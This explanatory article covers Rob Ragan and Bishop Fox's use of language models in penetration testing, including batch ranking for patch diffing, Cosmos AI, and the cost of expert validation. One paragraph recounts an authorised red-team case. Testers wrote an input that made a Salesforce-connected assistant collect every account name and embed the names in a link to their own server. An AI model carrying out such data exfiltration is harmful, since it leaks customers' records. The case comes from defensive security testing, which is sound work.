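# Rob Ragan on AI-assisted offensive security and automated penetration testing

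## Rob Ragan's work and public statements on AI in penetration testing

Rob Ragan is Principal Technology Strategist at Bishop Fox, a company that specialises in offensive security, which means using attackers' methods, with permission, to find weaknesses in clients' systems and improve their defences. Since 2023 Ragan has argued that language models (AI systems that learn from text and can read and write prose and code) greatly extend what a human tester can do. He also holds that experts must check what the models find. If a model reports a hundred suspected weaknesses in an afternoon, somebody has to find out which are real, and that checking may take up the time the model saved.

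### What happens in a penetration test

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find and report its weaknesses. If a retailer wants its online shop tested, the first step is scoping, in which the retailer and the testers agree on which applications and network addresses the testers may attack, and the retailer signs an authorisation. According to the notes to *Pentesting 101* (2025), a podcast conversation with Warren Houghton, this agreement protects the testers legally and helps them avoid accidentally bringing down a critical service.

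In the next step, reconnaissance, the testers gather information about the target, such as its login pages, the software behind them, and a forgotten server that still runs last year's version of the shop. The systems and entry points that an attacker could reach make up the retailer's attack surface. The testers then look for weaknesses in it. One of them might notice that the web address of an order page ends in the order number, and suspect that a customer could change the number to read a stranger's order. This is a candidate finding, a suspected weakness that nobody has confirmed.

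The tester confirms the weakness by exploiting it. They log in as one customer, change the number, and see another customer's name and home address. This step, called validation, establishes that the weakness is real, that an attacker could exploit it, and that it is serious enough to fix. A good tester also asks where the weakness leads, since a minor leak on one page sometimes gives an attacker what they need to get past another. The testers then report each finding with the steps to reproduce it, its severity and a suggested repair. Once the retailer's developers have made the repair, the testers retest it by trying the same attack again, and the finding stays open until the attack fails.

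Much of the time a penetration test takes is spent on things other than hacking. In Bishop Fox's *Most Security Programs Test a Fraction of Their Applications. That Changes Today*, a February 2026 post, Ragan lists scoping calls, questionnaires, contract negotiations and weeks of scheduling before a consultant touches the application. The post promotes a service that removes most of these steps, so Ragan has good reason to emphasize them, but the list describes how consultancies ordinarily work.

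A vulnerability scan does less than a penetration test. A program sends a standard set of probes to the target, compares the responses with known patterns of weakness, and stops once it has listed the candidate findings. A scanner might well detect that the shop runs an outdated web server, but it is much less likely to detect the problem with the order numbers, because the page's response looks normal unless one knows whose order it is. Bishop Fox's *Application Portfolio Penetration Testing Solutions Brief* calls scanner coverage "broad but shallow" and says the client's own staff must sort the findings by likelihood and severity and discard false positives, which are reported weaknesses that do not exist or that nobody could exploit. Bishop Fox sells penetration testing as the alternative, but few people who have read a raw scanner report would dispute its description.

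Continuous testing differs from both in its timing because it repeats the reconnaissance and the attacks as the software changes. A conventional test covers the shop only as it was during the week of the test, so it would miss a hole that a release could open the following Tuesday. Continuous testing may use scanners, people, AI or a mixture, so a buyer can't judge its quality from the word "continuous", which only describes how often the testing happens.

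### From building scanners to testing with people

Ragan started out working on security scanners. According to his Bishop Fox author page, *Rob Ragan*, he was a software engineer at SPI Dynamics, where he worked on the dynamic analysis engine of WebInspect, which examines a web application from outside while it runs, and the static analysis engine of DevInspect, which examines code without running it. He also worked at the Application Security Center of Hewlett-Packard, which had bought SPI Dynamics in 2007.

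Ragan then moved to Bishop Fox, a firm that sells expert attention, and took charge of strategy for what the company calls continuous security automation. Before capable language models arrived, his talks included one in 2019 on the abuse of lookalike domain names and one in 2020 on patterns of breach in cloud systems. *Rob Ragan*, a profile on the website of the San Francisco security conference BSidesSF, credits him with 15 years in security and describes language models as a recent interest, so his work on automation came before his work on AI. It may matter that Ragan has been an engineer whose own program produced false positives.

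Ragan's title has varied. The conference profile lists him as "Principal Architect & Researcher", and the biography under the February 2026 post describes him as both Principal Technology Strategist and Principal Researcher. The author page gives Principal Technology Strategist as his current position.

### AI as the tester's tool and AI as the target

Material on Ragan and "AI pentesting" covers both using AI to attack ordinary systems, such as the retailer's shop, and attacking systems that contain AI. This account is about AI as a tool, but much of what Ragan said publicly in 2023 and 2024 was about AI as a target, and it is easy to confuse the two when quoting him.

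In a July 2024 interview with Kathryn Shih for the venture-capital firm Forgepoint Capital, Ragan described a client whose employees could ask a language model about customer accounts (Ragan and Shih, 2024, *Tales from the Forefront*). A plug-in gave the model access to the client's records in Salesforce, a sales database. Bishop Fox's testers wrote an input that made the system retrieve every account name, put the names into a web address, and display that address as a link to a server the testers controlled. When a user interacted with the link, the names went to the testers. The AI system leaked the data, but Ragan does not mention the testers using AI to carry out the attack.

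The interview is a full text in question-and-answer form, so the words are Ragan's own, which is surprisingly rare in this record. The setting is also friendly, because Forgepoint invests in Bishop Fox and lists its vacancies on a jobs board for portfolio firms.

### Who does the work, and who checks it

People who talk about AI in penetration testing often mean quite different ways of dividing the work between humans and software. Three of these differ in where human judgement enters.

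In assisted testing, a person runs the test with AI tools and uses their own judgement at every step. The tester might ask a model to summarise a long code file or draft a script, then decide what to do with the result. The number of tests a firm can run still depends on how many testers it has, though each tester may complete more.

In exploration with validation, AI does the searching and people then check what it finds. Bishop Fox says its Cosmos AI system, announced in February 2026, works this way, with the software exploring an application and the firm's consultants validating the findings before the client sees them. This approach is limited by how quickly experts can review the candidate findings. Experts can also remove false findings more easily than they can add ones the AI missed, a problem that assisted testing shares only in part.

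In autonomous testing, AI agents, which are language models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal, run the test without people, and software also validates the findings. XBOW is the usual example. At the RSAC security conference in 2026, its chief information and security officer, Nico Waisman, told theCUBE how swarms of agents attack web applications while a separate validator reduces false positives. XBOW also reached first place on the leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders to report weaknesses. That is real evidence, since participants climb the ranking by submitting reports that companies accept. But the ranking doesn't measure how many weaknesses the agents would miss in a particular application, which is what a buyer of a penetration test wants to know.

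Sellers' views on autonomous testing mostly match what they sell. Bishop Fox objects that AI-only platforms leave validation to the client's staff. Whether that objection applies to XBOW depends on how good its automated validator is. XBOW's *Closing the Gap Between Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation* argues that conventional tests are periodic and rely on scarce human expertise, while AI-assisted programmers produce code faster than anyone can test it. According to the notes for *Agent Pentest Benchmarking*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast AI Security Ops, human-guided systems "consistently outperform" fully autonomous ones in complex environments. But the podcast belongs to Black Hills Information Security, which employs human testers.

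Ragan's best-known phrase, an "Iron Man suit" for human security testers, describes AI-assisted testing. The notes to *Bishop Fox's Rob Ragan on the 'Iron Man' suit for pen testers*, a May 2025 episode of CyberScoop's Safe Mode podcast, speak of his vision of building one. The comic-book suit gives its wearer strength and flight and usually goes where the wearer takes it, so the image suggests a person in command of each move. Other people in the field use different images. In Cybersecurity Where You Are's *The Present and Future of AI-enabled Pentesting*, Ed Skoudis, president of the SANS Technology Institute, discusses "wranglers, matadors, and centaurs". The centaur, a name chess players gave to teams of human and computer, is similar to the suit. A wrangler sounds more like someone who manages a group of agents.

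Nine months after the podcast, Ragan was presenting Cosmos AI, in which an expert inspects the results at the end of the process. The person inside the suit had a different role. Ragan may see no conflict, and a firm can offer both, with assisted testing for the most important applications. Still, evidence that AI makes testers stronger is not necessarily evidence that AI can do the testing while experts check the results, or vice versa.

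### The statements from 2023 to 2026

Ragan's earliest statement of the case for AI is a 2023 episode of the Security Conversations podcast, *Rob Ragan on the excitement of AI solving security problems*, which survives in writing only as a list of takeaways. These include the points that AI can augment human intelligence and automate time-consuming tasks, "freeing up human resources for more strategic work", along with a comparison of AI to the internet and the industrial revolution. Another takeaway is that penetration testing is hard to scale because quality becomes difficult to maintain as the team grows. Together, these points help explain why a testing firm would want AI. The takeaways are not attributed to a speaker, so some may reflect the host's views as much as Ragan's. None mentions experts checking a model's findings.

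The notes to the AI CyberSecurity Podcast episode *The Evolution of Pentesting with AI* (4 April 2024) offer even less. They list the questions with timestamps but none of the answers, so they reveal little about Ragan's views. For roughly the first twenty minutes, the hosts asked about AI as a tool, including where a team should start and what AI does for source code analysis. They then spent about as long on how to test language models, before returning briefly to whether AI was changing the work of red teams, the testers who imitate a real adversary. The listed resources cover both subjects, and include Pentest Muse, an AI assistant for testers, as well as garak and PyRIT, which probe AI models for weaknesses.

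In March 2025, Ragan joined a Dark Reading panel on how much AI speeds up attackers and defenders. His employer, Bishop Fox, posted a summary in April, which is a better source than a list of questions but a worse one than a transcript. The "Iron Man suit" episode followed in May, and its written record also comes from the outlet rather than from Ragan. CyberScoop's one-paragraph notes mention lessons from developing "adaptive AI tools" but don't describe what the tools did. The quotation marks around "Iron Man" suggest that the phrase was Ragan's, though CyberScoop wrote the sentence around it.

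In the February 2026 post, which he signed, Ragan argues that organisations test too few of their applications, that AI can help them test more, and that experts must validate every finding because models hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. The post is the latest item on Bishop Fox's list of his writing and talks. It is the fullest statement of his position on AI as a tool, but it is also an advertisement and the most commercially motivated of the sources. The written records of his more relaxed conversations are mostly other people's notes.

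### Starlog

Later articles under Ragan's byline appear on Starlog, a website he founded that covers software projects, many of them security tools. By June 2026, Starlog's author page, *Rob Ragan*, listed 1,665 articles.

A language model wrote the articles. Starlog's *Contributors* describes the method. When a user stars a project on GitHub, the site where programmers publish code, Anthropic's model Claude reads the source code and generates an article, which appears under the user's name. An automated scoring system decides which articles are good enough, and contributors can review pending ones before they go live. For $29 a month, anyone can have articles generated for ten projects a month.

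None of the individual articles was labelled as AI-written, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) reported in *Starlog And The Case Of The Missing 'LLM' Tag*, though the blogger added later the same day that the contributors' page did "come clean". hrbrmstr had looked into the site after a GitHub account posted 383 notices in five days telling developers that Starlog had covered their projects. The articles that hrbrmstr checked described the projects accurately and were frank about their limitations.

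The articles' dates don't help establish when they were published. In May, hrbrmstr (2026), in *Starlog And The Case Of The Missing Feed*, found that every article was now dated that month, about 1,600 of them between 7 and 15 May. The blogger suspected an attempt to hide the history of automated publication, but re-importing the site in bulk would leave the same pattern. The blogger also took the site's empty news feed as evidence of concealment, but the feed soon had entries again.

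Starlog has an article under Ragan's name on Nebula, an AI assistant for penetration testers, and another called "CVE-Bench: Testing Whether AI Agents Can Actually Hack". Unless he endorses them elsewhere, they aren't evidence of his views on AI in penetration testing, because they are Claude's reading of somebody's code. The byline also doesn't guarantee that an expert caught the mistakes. For example, hrbrmstr cites an article on Project Sonar, a collection of internet scanning data from the security company Rapid7, that didn't mention that the data had been behind a paywall since 2022.

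## How Bishop Fox uses language models for reconnaissance, ranking and vulnerability research

Ragan worked on automating reconnaissance for years before language models could help with it. His 2019 and 2020 talks both addressed the problem that a large company often doesn't know what it has on the internet. For example, an employee might start a test server, forget about it, and leave a copy of the source code where any visitor can download it.

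### Finding exposed systems before language models

Scanners look only for known patterns of weakness, so Ragan and his Bishop Fox colleague Oscar Salazar proposed "perceptual analysis" in *Pose a Threat* (2019), a method for finding exposures "without exactly knowing what we're looking for".

According to tl;dr sec's *Pose a Threat*, a detailed summary of the talk, the software collects a company's domain names from public sources, tries a list of likely page addresses on each, and takes a screenshot of every page that responds. It then computes a code for each screenshot, with similar images getting similar codes, and uses the codes to group pages that look alike. A person looks through the groups for unusual pages, such as one that lists somebody's files, and can dismiss a thousand identical login pages at a glance.

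Ragan and Salazar tried this on 88,022 addresses at Elastic Beanstalk, an Amazon service that hosts web applications. The software made 880,220 requests, took 52,586 screenshots and flagged 4,007 as interesting. Human reviewers then confirmed 321 exposures, including passwords and encryption keys in source code. They took 30 minutes, less than half a second per flagged screenshot, so they must have judged many of them in groups. Nobody knows how many exposures were among the 48,579 screenshots the software set aside. Bishop Fox later patented the technique and, according to its *Perceptual Analysis*, intended it for Cosmos, the platform whose name Cosmos AI shares.

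Ragan's *SmogCloud* (2020) is a free tool that reads the configuration of a company's own Amazon Web Services accounts and lists the services that anyone on the internet can reach. It can cover hundreds of accounts and, as tl;dr sec noted, finds systems that nobody uses any more. Cloud services appear and disappear so quickly that an occasional scan from outside misses many of them, so the inventory has to run continuously. According to the talk's abstract, in Bishop Fox's *Rob Ragan to Present at Black Hat 2020*, the "further analysis" is done by a security team, so people still had to decide whether a service should be public and whether it had a weakness.

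### What a language model adds to reconnaissance

Perceptual analysis can detect that a page looks unusual, but not what the page is for. A language model can read the text and reasonably guess that one forgotten site handles payroll and another advertised a conference in 2017. Caleb Gross, a former director of Bishop Fox's Capability Development team, describes this use on his website, noperator. The model compares a company's internet-facing applications and picks those that most deserve a manual test, based on their age, complexity and apparent business function. Gross had worked on that problem for years. He had not yet found an efficient way to add a new system to a list the model had already ranked, which continuous testing would need.

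Bishop Fox has published little about how well this works. Its 2025 guide, *LLM-Assisted Vulnerability Research*, lists attack surface discovery among the company's language-model projects, along with code analysis, test planning and report generation. The guide reports "promising results across the board" but gives figures only for patch diffing. On a later page about Cosmos AI, the company says the system helps testers "map attack surfaces faster", but it gives no measurements.

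For a related task, Gross had a program explore a web application from a set of training exercises and list the places where it accepts input. A language model ranked those places by how likely the input was to reach a database, and an existing testing tool tried the top ones. The process took 74 seconds to detect an SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker slip commands into a database query. The exercises contain such flaws by design, so the time on a client's system could be quite different.

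AIMap, which Bishop Fox (2026) released in April, finds AI systems that their owners have left open to the internet and gives each a risk score from zero to ten. It probably doesn't use a language model to do this, since the announcement describes searches of existing internet-scan data and specialised probes, with AI as the target. A team built it in one afternoon at a hackathon. AIMap is evidence that reconnaissance has become easy to automate, but not that a language model does it well.

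### How Raink ranks a long list

Bishop Fox's best-documented use of language models is in patch diffing, which means comparing software before and after a security fix to locate the flaw. When a vendor repairs a firewall, it publishes new firmware (the software built into the device) and an often vague advisory. A testing firm wants to find the flaw quickly to check whether its clients are exposed, and attackers want to find it too. One update can change more than a thousand functions, the small blocks of code that make up a program, and perhaps one of them contains the fix. In an October 2025 talk, Gross described the difficulty as "not knowing which to do", since an expert who reaches the right function will usually recognise the flaw.

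In *Patch Perfect*, Gross and Shomo (2024) presented a way to use language models for this choice, and Bishop Fox then released it as a tool called Raink. In a post for Bishop Fox, Gross illustrated why simpler approaches fail by giving ChatGPT all 1,445 internet domain endings, such as .com and .edu, and asking which were the most mathematical. It returned 16, several of which weren't on his list.

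Asking the model to score each item separately avoids that problem, but the scores are inconsistent and bunch together near the top of the scale. The industry's own severity scores have the same defect. Gross counted more than 200 vulnerabilities in 2025 with the maximum score of 10, so the score doesn't help someone decide which to look at first. Models are better at comparing two items, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Comparing every pair of functions in a patch that changes 1,500 of them takes 1,500 × 1,499 ÷ 2, or 1,124,250, calls.

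Raink shuffles the 1,500 functions and divides them into 150 batches of ten. For each batch, the model receives the advisory and ranks the ten functions by relevance, so one pass through the whole list takes 150 calls. If any functions are missing from the model's response, Raink repeats the call. Each function's rank in its batch, from 1 to 10, is its score for that pass.

The tool then reshuffles the list and repeats the process. If a function's positions over *t* passes are *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₜ, its overall score is their average, (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₜ) ÷ *t*. A function that concerns the flaw will come first or second in almost any batch, while one with a reworded error message will usually rank much lower. After ten passes and 1,500 calls, each function has shared a batch with at most 90 others, so the order is only an estimate. It is least accurate in the middle of the list, where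 an exact order isn't needed.

Next, Raink keeps the top half and ranks those 750 functions again in new batches, then the top half of those, until one function is left. Each round takes about half as many calls as the one before, for a total of roughly 3,000. Gross's run on a real patch of 1,651 functions took 3,280 calls, which is consistent with this estimate. The default batch size is ten, but users can change it. For the patch-diffing test in the Bishop Fox post, Gross used twenty passes with batches of three.

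A later version, SiftRank, tests whether the order has settled instead of running a fixed number of passes. Gross (2025) explains in *Sift or Get Off the PoC* that the sorted scores usually show a bend that separates a few consistently relevant items from the rest. In his example settings, once the bend has stayed in the same place for five passes, the program sets aside the items below it and ranks the others again. A limit of 50 passes per round keeps the amount of computation proportional to the length of the list.

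Raink always ranks something first, even if nothing on the list is relevant, so it is a tool for triage. Gross acknowledges that checking the top result still takes some human analysis. Rankings are also hard to judge when there is no right answer. Gross ranked about 2,700 popular software projects by how much they deserved a security researcher's attention, and the Linux kernel came first, which is sensible. But he said that when he doesn't like the results, he adjusts the prompt until they are closer to what he would expect. That may be fine for a researcher who wants help applying their own judgement to a long list, but it can't show that the judgement is good. Patch diffing is a better test because one can check whether the tool found the fix.

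### The firmware work

In *The Promise and Perils of AI*, its summary of Ragan's Dark Reading panel, Bishop Fox writes that its team "used AI to expedite firmware vulnerability discovery", but doesn't credit the remark to Ragan or describe the work. Gross's writing comes closest to a first-hand account.

His early results were mixed. In the Bishop Fox post's test, Raink ranked the function with the fix first in three of five runs, and on average within the top 7 per cent. In a patch with 1,500 changed functions, the top 7 per cent is 105 functions, which is still a lot to read.

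The run on 1,651 functions went better. The vendor had removed the functions' names from the firmware, so the model had to work out from the code what each one did. Using GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, Raink ranked the correct function first in five minutes for 30 cents. A human analyst confirmed the result. Gross also reports applying the method to patches from Fortinet, Citrix, Check Point and SonicWall, but he doesn't give a success rate.

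The SiftRank paper describes one SonicWall case in detail. In January 2025 SonicWall disclosed a flaw that let attackers bypass the login on its firewalls, and the patch changed 2,197 functions. A language model first summarised each function in a few sentences. Gross then had SiftRank order the functions, alone and in pairs where one calls the other, by their relevance to the advisory. The ranking took 99 seconds and cost $0.82, or about three minutes and $1.47 with the other steps. He grouped related functions from the results into 119 clusters, and the flaw was in the top cluster, which had five functions.

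The pairs and clusters mattered because the flawed function had a relatively low weight by itself. It rose to the top partly because it was connected to other functions that handled logins. Gross estimates that reading all the changes by hand would take days, so even a list of five functions with one right answer saves a lot of work. This was a single case, and he checked the result against research others had already published. He also reports using SiftRank to find previously unknown flaws in widely used commercial appliances, but gives no details.

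### Williams's patch-diffing experiment

Jon Williams, a security engineer at Bishop Fox whom Gross thanks for early work on the idea, ran the most systematic test of the method. In *LLM-Assisted Vulnerability Research*, he tried three Anthropic models on four known vulnerabilities in 2025. All four were CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, with severity scores of at least 9.4 out of 10. An attacker could exploit each remotely without logging in.

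For each case, Williams used conventional tools to translate the old and new versions of the program into readable code and extract the functions that had changed. He first prompted the model to name each function, summarise its purpose and describe the change. He then gave it these summaries with the vendor's advisory and had it rank the functions by relevance, using Raink's method of repeated batches. Williams recorded the vulnerable function's position in the ranking, or the better position if there were two such functions. He planned ten runs for each model and case.

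The table shows how many completed runs placed a vulnerable function in the top 25, then the average time and cost per run.

| Type of flaw (changed functions) | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information disclosure (27) | 10 of 10; 23 min; $0.72 | 10 of 10; 8 min; $2.71 | 10 of 10; 39 min; $2.70 |
| Format string (134) | 0 of 10; 5 min; $0.43 | 10 of 10; 6 min; $1.71 | 10 of 10; 7 min; $1.66 |
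| Authorisation bypass (1,424) | 8 of 9; 39 min; $9.26 | 10 of 10; 42 min; $35.52 | 0 of 6; 412 min; $34.71 |
| Stack buffer overflow (708) | 7 of 9; 22 min; $5.77 | 0 of 10; 28 min; $22.30 | 0 of 10; 88 min; $21.79 |

The top-five counts were the same except for Haiku, which managed seven of nine on the authorisation bypass and none on the overflow.

Bishop Fox's headline figure is that 66 per cent of tests put a vulnerable function in the top 25, which matches 75 of the 114 completed runs. This slightly overstates the method's performance, because the information disclosure patch had only 27 changed functions, two of them vulnerable, so a random order would almost always put one in the top 25. Without that patch, the rate is 45 of 84, or 54 per cent. The top-five results are more impressive. All 30 runs on the information disclosure patch put a vulnerable function in the top five, compared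 with about a third expected by chance, and Sonnet 3.7 did so in every run on a patch with 1,424 changes.

Every run on the overflow case failed at first because the advisory contained little that could identify the flaw and most of the 708 changes involved stack canaries, guard values that help a program detect this kind of overflow. When Williams told the models to ignore changes related to the canaries, only Haiku, the cheapest of the three, ranked the vulnerable function in the top 25. He thought a human analyst would have struggled too. The method matches code to a description, so it has little to match against when the vendor describes almost nothing, which is also when a researcher most needs help.

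Sonnet 4's failure on the authorisation bypass is harder to interpret. Williams blamed a low limit on requests to Amazon, which hosted the model, and expected that without it Sonnet 4 would do about as well as the older Sonnet. The limit would explain the average time of nearly seven hours and the four runs that never finished, but it is less clear why the six that finished all failed. Bishop Fox's shorter account, *Vulnerability Discovery with LLM-Powered Patch Diffing*, lists the result as zero of ten and leaves out the request limit.

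Williams concluded that most patch analyses would benefit from a first pass by AI, which is easy to accept because even $35 buys very little of an expert's time. But he didn't time human analysts on the same patches, so the experiment doesn't measure how much time the models save. In its guide, Bishop Fox also prefers "targeted" uses like patch analysis, which help an expert with a particular task, over "holistic" systems that try to run a whole test.

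### How the results have aged

The prices went out of date first. Gross's SonicWall run in late 2025 cost $1.47 with a small OpenAI model. Williams had paid about 24 times as much per run for Sonnet 3.7 on the authorisation bypass, whose patch had fewer changed functions. The two procedures differed, so the lower cost can't all be attributed to the model.

The models have also improved at finding flaws without an advisory. In 2026 the security company Forescout repeated a 2025 test in which 55 per cent of 50 models had failed at basic vulnerability research. In the 2025 test, Sonnet 3.7, the best performer in Williams's experiment, found one of two planted flaws and partly identified the other. All eight models tested in 2026 found both. Forescout had also switched from having a researcher chat with the models to running them as agents that could use analysis tools themselves, so the improvement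 reflects better tools as well as better models.

Forescout then gave the eight models a harder task, which was to find a critical flaw in OpenNDS, real software that runs the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. Each model had five attempts. Only five of the 40 attempts succeeded, three of them by Claude Opus 4.6, and 28 produced false positives that an expert would have had to discard. In one of its successful attempts, Opus found a previously unreported flaw that Forescout's researchers had missed when they examined the code by hand.

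Which code a model is given still makes a large difference. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models on two flaws that Anthropic had found with its more powerful Mythos model. When the models received the whole file, they gave the right function as their main finding in only three of 80 runs. When they received just that function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified at least part of the flaw every time, though Gemini 3.1 Pro missed one of the two flaws in all eight runs. Semgrep has a commercial interest in this result because it sells software that picks out suspicious code, but the result also supports Gross's view that choosing where to look is much of the work.

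These tests used models from early 2026 and probably understate what the best models can do now. Neither test included Mythos. By the time of Forescout's report, Anthropic's Project Glasswing had already used an unreleased model to find thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, including one in OpenBSD that had reportedly gone unnoticed for 27 years. Ranking code may matter less as models get better at reading all of it, but thousands of findings also need ranking. Bishop Fox described validation and prioritisation as "becoming the primary bottlenecks" in its announcement of an April 2026 session, *AI Security in the Age of Project Glasswing & GPT-5.4 Cyber*.

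## Testing more applications with AI while experts check the findings

Raink helps an expert with one task, while Cosmos AI carries out much of the test itself. Ragan argued for it in his February 2026 post for Bishop Fox. The post is an advertisement, but readers can check the steps of its argument.

### The argument for wider coverage

Ragan assumes that experts have never tested most of a typical company's applications. He cites no survey, but the claim would surprise few people who have worked in a large company. He blames the calls, contracts and scheduling before each test, rather than a lack of tools. AI, together with a simpler way of ordering a test, removes much of this work. But AI also reports flaws that don't exist, and engineers who have spent time chasing them stop trusting the security team. Ragan concludes that experts must check every finding before the client sees it.

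The second step combines two of the obstacles Ragan lists, coordination and the consultant's own time. AI mainly reduces the consultant's time. A firm could reduce coordination without AI by dropping its questionnaires and standardising its contracts. The conclusion also assumes that software can't do the checking, which companies such as XBOW dispute.

An earlier version of the post, Bishop Fox's *What If Requesting a Penetration Test Was as Simple*, made nearly the same argument. The later version adds that Cosmos AI gets through login pages automatically. But Bishop Fox's current service page, *AI-Powered Application Penetration Testing*, says that humans handle complex authentication, which is probably closer to what happens.

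### From a web address to a validated finding

The client submits an application's web address and, for tests that go past the login page, a set of credentials. Findings appear on a dashboard during the test, once Bishop Fox's testers have confirmed them. At the launch, Bishop Fox (2026) promised final results within five business days. Clients never operate the software, which Bishop Fox's *Meet Cosmos AI* describes as an internal engine that is neither fully autonomous nor a replacement for human testers.

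Bishop Fox's case study *How Cosmos AI and Human Expertise Work Together to Strengthen Application Security* gives the most detailed account of a test. A financial services organisation supplied a test application that simulated accounts, transfers and trading. Cosmos AI identified the technology behind the application, then logged in as an administrator and found more than 20 endpoints, the addresses where the application accepts requests. It turned these into tasks for eight agents, each with a speciality such as injecting commands or gaining extra privileges. The agents finished in 3 hours and 17 minutes and produced 35 candidate findings.

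A consultant confirmed 12 of the 35 findings and rejected 11 as false. The other 12 were presumably duplicates. In one impressive confirmed finding, an agent ran a test that no scanner template contains. It tried to transfer minus $1,000,000 to another account, and the application credited the attacker with a million dollars.

The consultant also tested the application by hand and found eight more weaknesses, including an SQL injection flaw and a function that let anyone reset the database without logging in. Four of the ten findings rated High came from the consultant alone. If the consultant had only checked the agents' candidates, the role Ragan describes for the expert, the client would have received 12 of the 20 confirmed findings. Bishop Fox advertises "zero false positives" in the final report, but the flaws the agents missed seem more important. The company doesn't say how many hours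 the consultant spent, or whether every Cosmos AI client gets the same manual testing.

Ragan argues that clients should judge AI by the measures their security programmes already report, and he sorts those programmes into five stages of maturity.

| Stage | Aim | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance readiness | Fix serious flaws before an audit | Open critical and high-severity findings; repairs made on time; applications tested per quarter |
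| Coverage expansion | Test more of the portfolio | Share tested at each level of importance; applications untested for 12 or 18 months |
| Operational excellence | Run testing efficiently | Average time to repair; share of repairs that pass a retest; cost per application |
| Pipeline integration | Test software as it is developed | Flaws that reach production; time from code change to feedback; developer satisfaction |
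| Return on investment | Justify spending to the board | Cost per flaw found; time to detection; losses avoided |

These measures are sensible, but several can improve without making anyone safer. The number of applications tested per quarter will rise if each test becomes shallower, and the cost per flaw will fall if testers report more trivial flaws. Only the count of flaws that reach production reveals much about what the tests missed, and it leaves out flaws that nobody has discovered.

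### Whether 30 per cent can become 80

Ragan says that organisations testing 30 per cent of their applications "can realistically target 80%" for the same annual spending. For a company with 200 applications, that means 160 tests instead of 60, so each test must cost 62.5 per cent less.

In Sequoia Capital's interview *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor*, XBOW's chief executive said a penetration test typically costs about $18,000. Sequoia is an investor in XBOW. At that price, 60 tests cost $1.08 million. For 160 tests to cost the same total, each would have to cost $6,750.

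Ragan attributes the saving to removing operational overhead, but it seems unlikely that overhead makes up $11,250 of an $18,000 test. Waiting six weeks for a consultant delays a test but doesn't add much to its price. Most of the reduction would have to come from consultants spending less time on each application, which may well be possible but depends on how good the AI is and how long the checking takes.

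Bishop Fox has published no data showing the reduction. Its service page and case study give no prices, and Ragan doesn't name a client that went from 30 to 80 per cent. XBOW similarly claims that a Fortune 50 organisation used its product to assess 180 applications in a month, but it doesn't give a price either.

Coverage also doesn't measure how thorough each test is. Bishop Fox's *Application Portfolio Penetration Testing* accounts for this by recommending deeper testing where the risk is higher. A company could still reasonably accept shallower tests to get more of them, since testers will often find more on their first day with an application nobody has examined than on their tenth day with one that experts test every year.

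### False positives and developers' trust

Ragan says developers will turn off a tool with "a 20% false positive rate" by the third sprint (a sprint is a short period of planned work, often two weeks). "False positive rate" can mean the share of reports that are false, which is what a developer notices, or, in statistics, the share of harmless cases that the tool wrongly flags.

A test's false positive rate can be much lower than the share of its positive results that are false. Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, explained this with a medical test that is 99 per cent accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 have the disease and 99 of them test positive. So do 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people. The false positive rate is 1 per cent, yet 99 per cent of the positive results are false. Exploitable flaws are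 rare too, so a model can judge nearly every piece of code correctly and still produce mostly false reports.

Ragan almost certainly means the share of reports. The best evidence on what developers will accept comes from a survey of 375 developers at Microsoft. *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis* (Christakis and Bird, 2016) asked them about tools that examine code without running it. Ninety per cent of the developers would accept a tool if up to 5 per cent of its results were false. That fell to 47 per cent of developers if 15 per cent of results were false, and to 24 per cent if 20 per cent were. These figures support Ragan's number reasonably well, but they record what developers said they would tolerate. Only 9 per cent had ever stopped using such tools, mainly because of a change in team policy, a move to another team or company, or the lack of a suitable tool.

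Google set a stricter limit. Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018), in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, describe a rule that a check is acceptable in code review only if developers ignore fewer than 10 per cent of its warnings. They count any warning that leads to no action as an "effective false positive", even if the flaw is real. One of them chose the 10 per cent limit "somewhat arbitrarily", though it seemed to work. An earlier attempt to show warnings in code review had ended partly because developers lost confidence in the results.

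False reports clearly drive developers away, and *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (2026), a literature review, found complaints about them in more than two-thirds of the papers it covered. But none of this work shows a threshold at 20 per cent, or that developers give up by the third sprint. It also concerns code warnings, which a developer can often dismiss in a minute, while a false penetration-test finding might take an afternoon to disprove. In the case study, 11 of Cosmos AI's 23 distinct candidates (48 per cent) were false, so by Ragan's standard developers would switch it off if they saw its raw output.

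### When checking becomes the bottleneck

An expert has to remove those false findings, which takes time the service was supposed to save. Bishop Fox itself called validation a bottleneck two months after Ragan's post.

The plan depends heavily on the checking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a conventional test takes 40 hours of an expert's time, so 60 tests take 2,400 hours. Suppose also that AI produces 20 candidate findings per application and an expert needs 30 minutes to check each one. Checking then takes 10 hours per application, or 1,600 hours for 160 applications, so the plan works with 800 hours to spare.

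To cover 160 applications, or 80 per cent of the portfolio, the experts can spend at most 2,400 ÷ 160, or 15 hours, on each. If a more thorough model returns 40 candidates per application, checking them takes 20 hours and the same experts can cover only 120 applications, or 60 per cent. If the model still returns 20 but the expert also spends eight hours testing by hand, each application takes 18 hours and coverage reaches about 67 per cent. Either result would at least double what the company tests now, so the bottleneck doesn't refute Ragan's argument. But reaching 80 per cent depends on the number of candidates per application and the minutes per check, and Bishop Fox hasn't published either figure for its clients.

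Better models won't necessarily leave experts with fewer reports to check. The share of valid security reports sent to curl, a networking tool that billions of devices use, fell from 15 per cent to 5 per cent in 2025 as people submitted AI-generated reports, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). In early 2026 the project stopped paying for reports. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, later wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that their quality was higher than ever, but they were arriving at twice the 2025 rate and he was spending almost all his days working through them. Even a good report takes time to verify, and then somebody has to fix the flaw.

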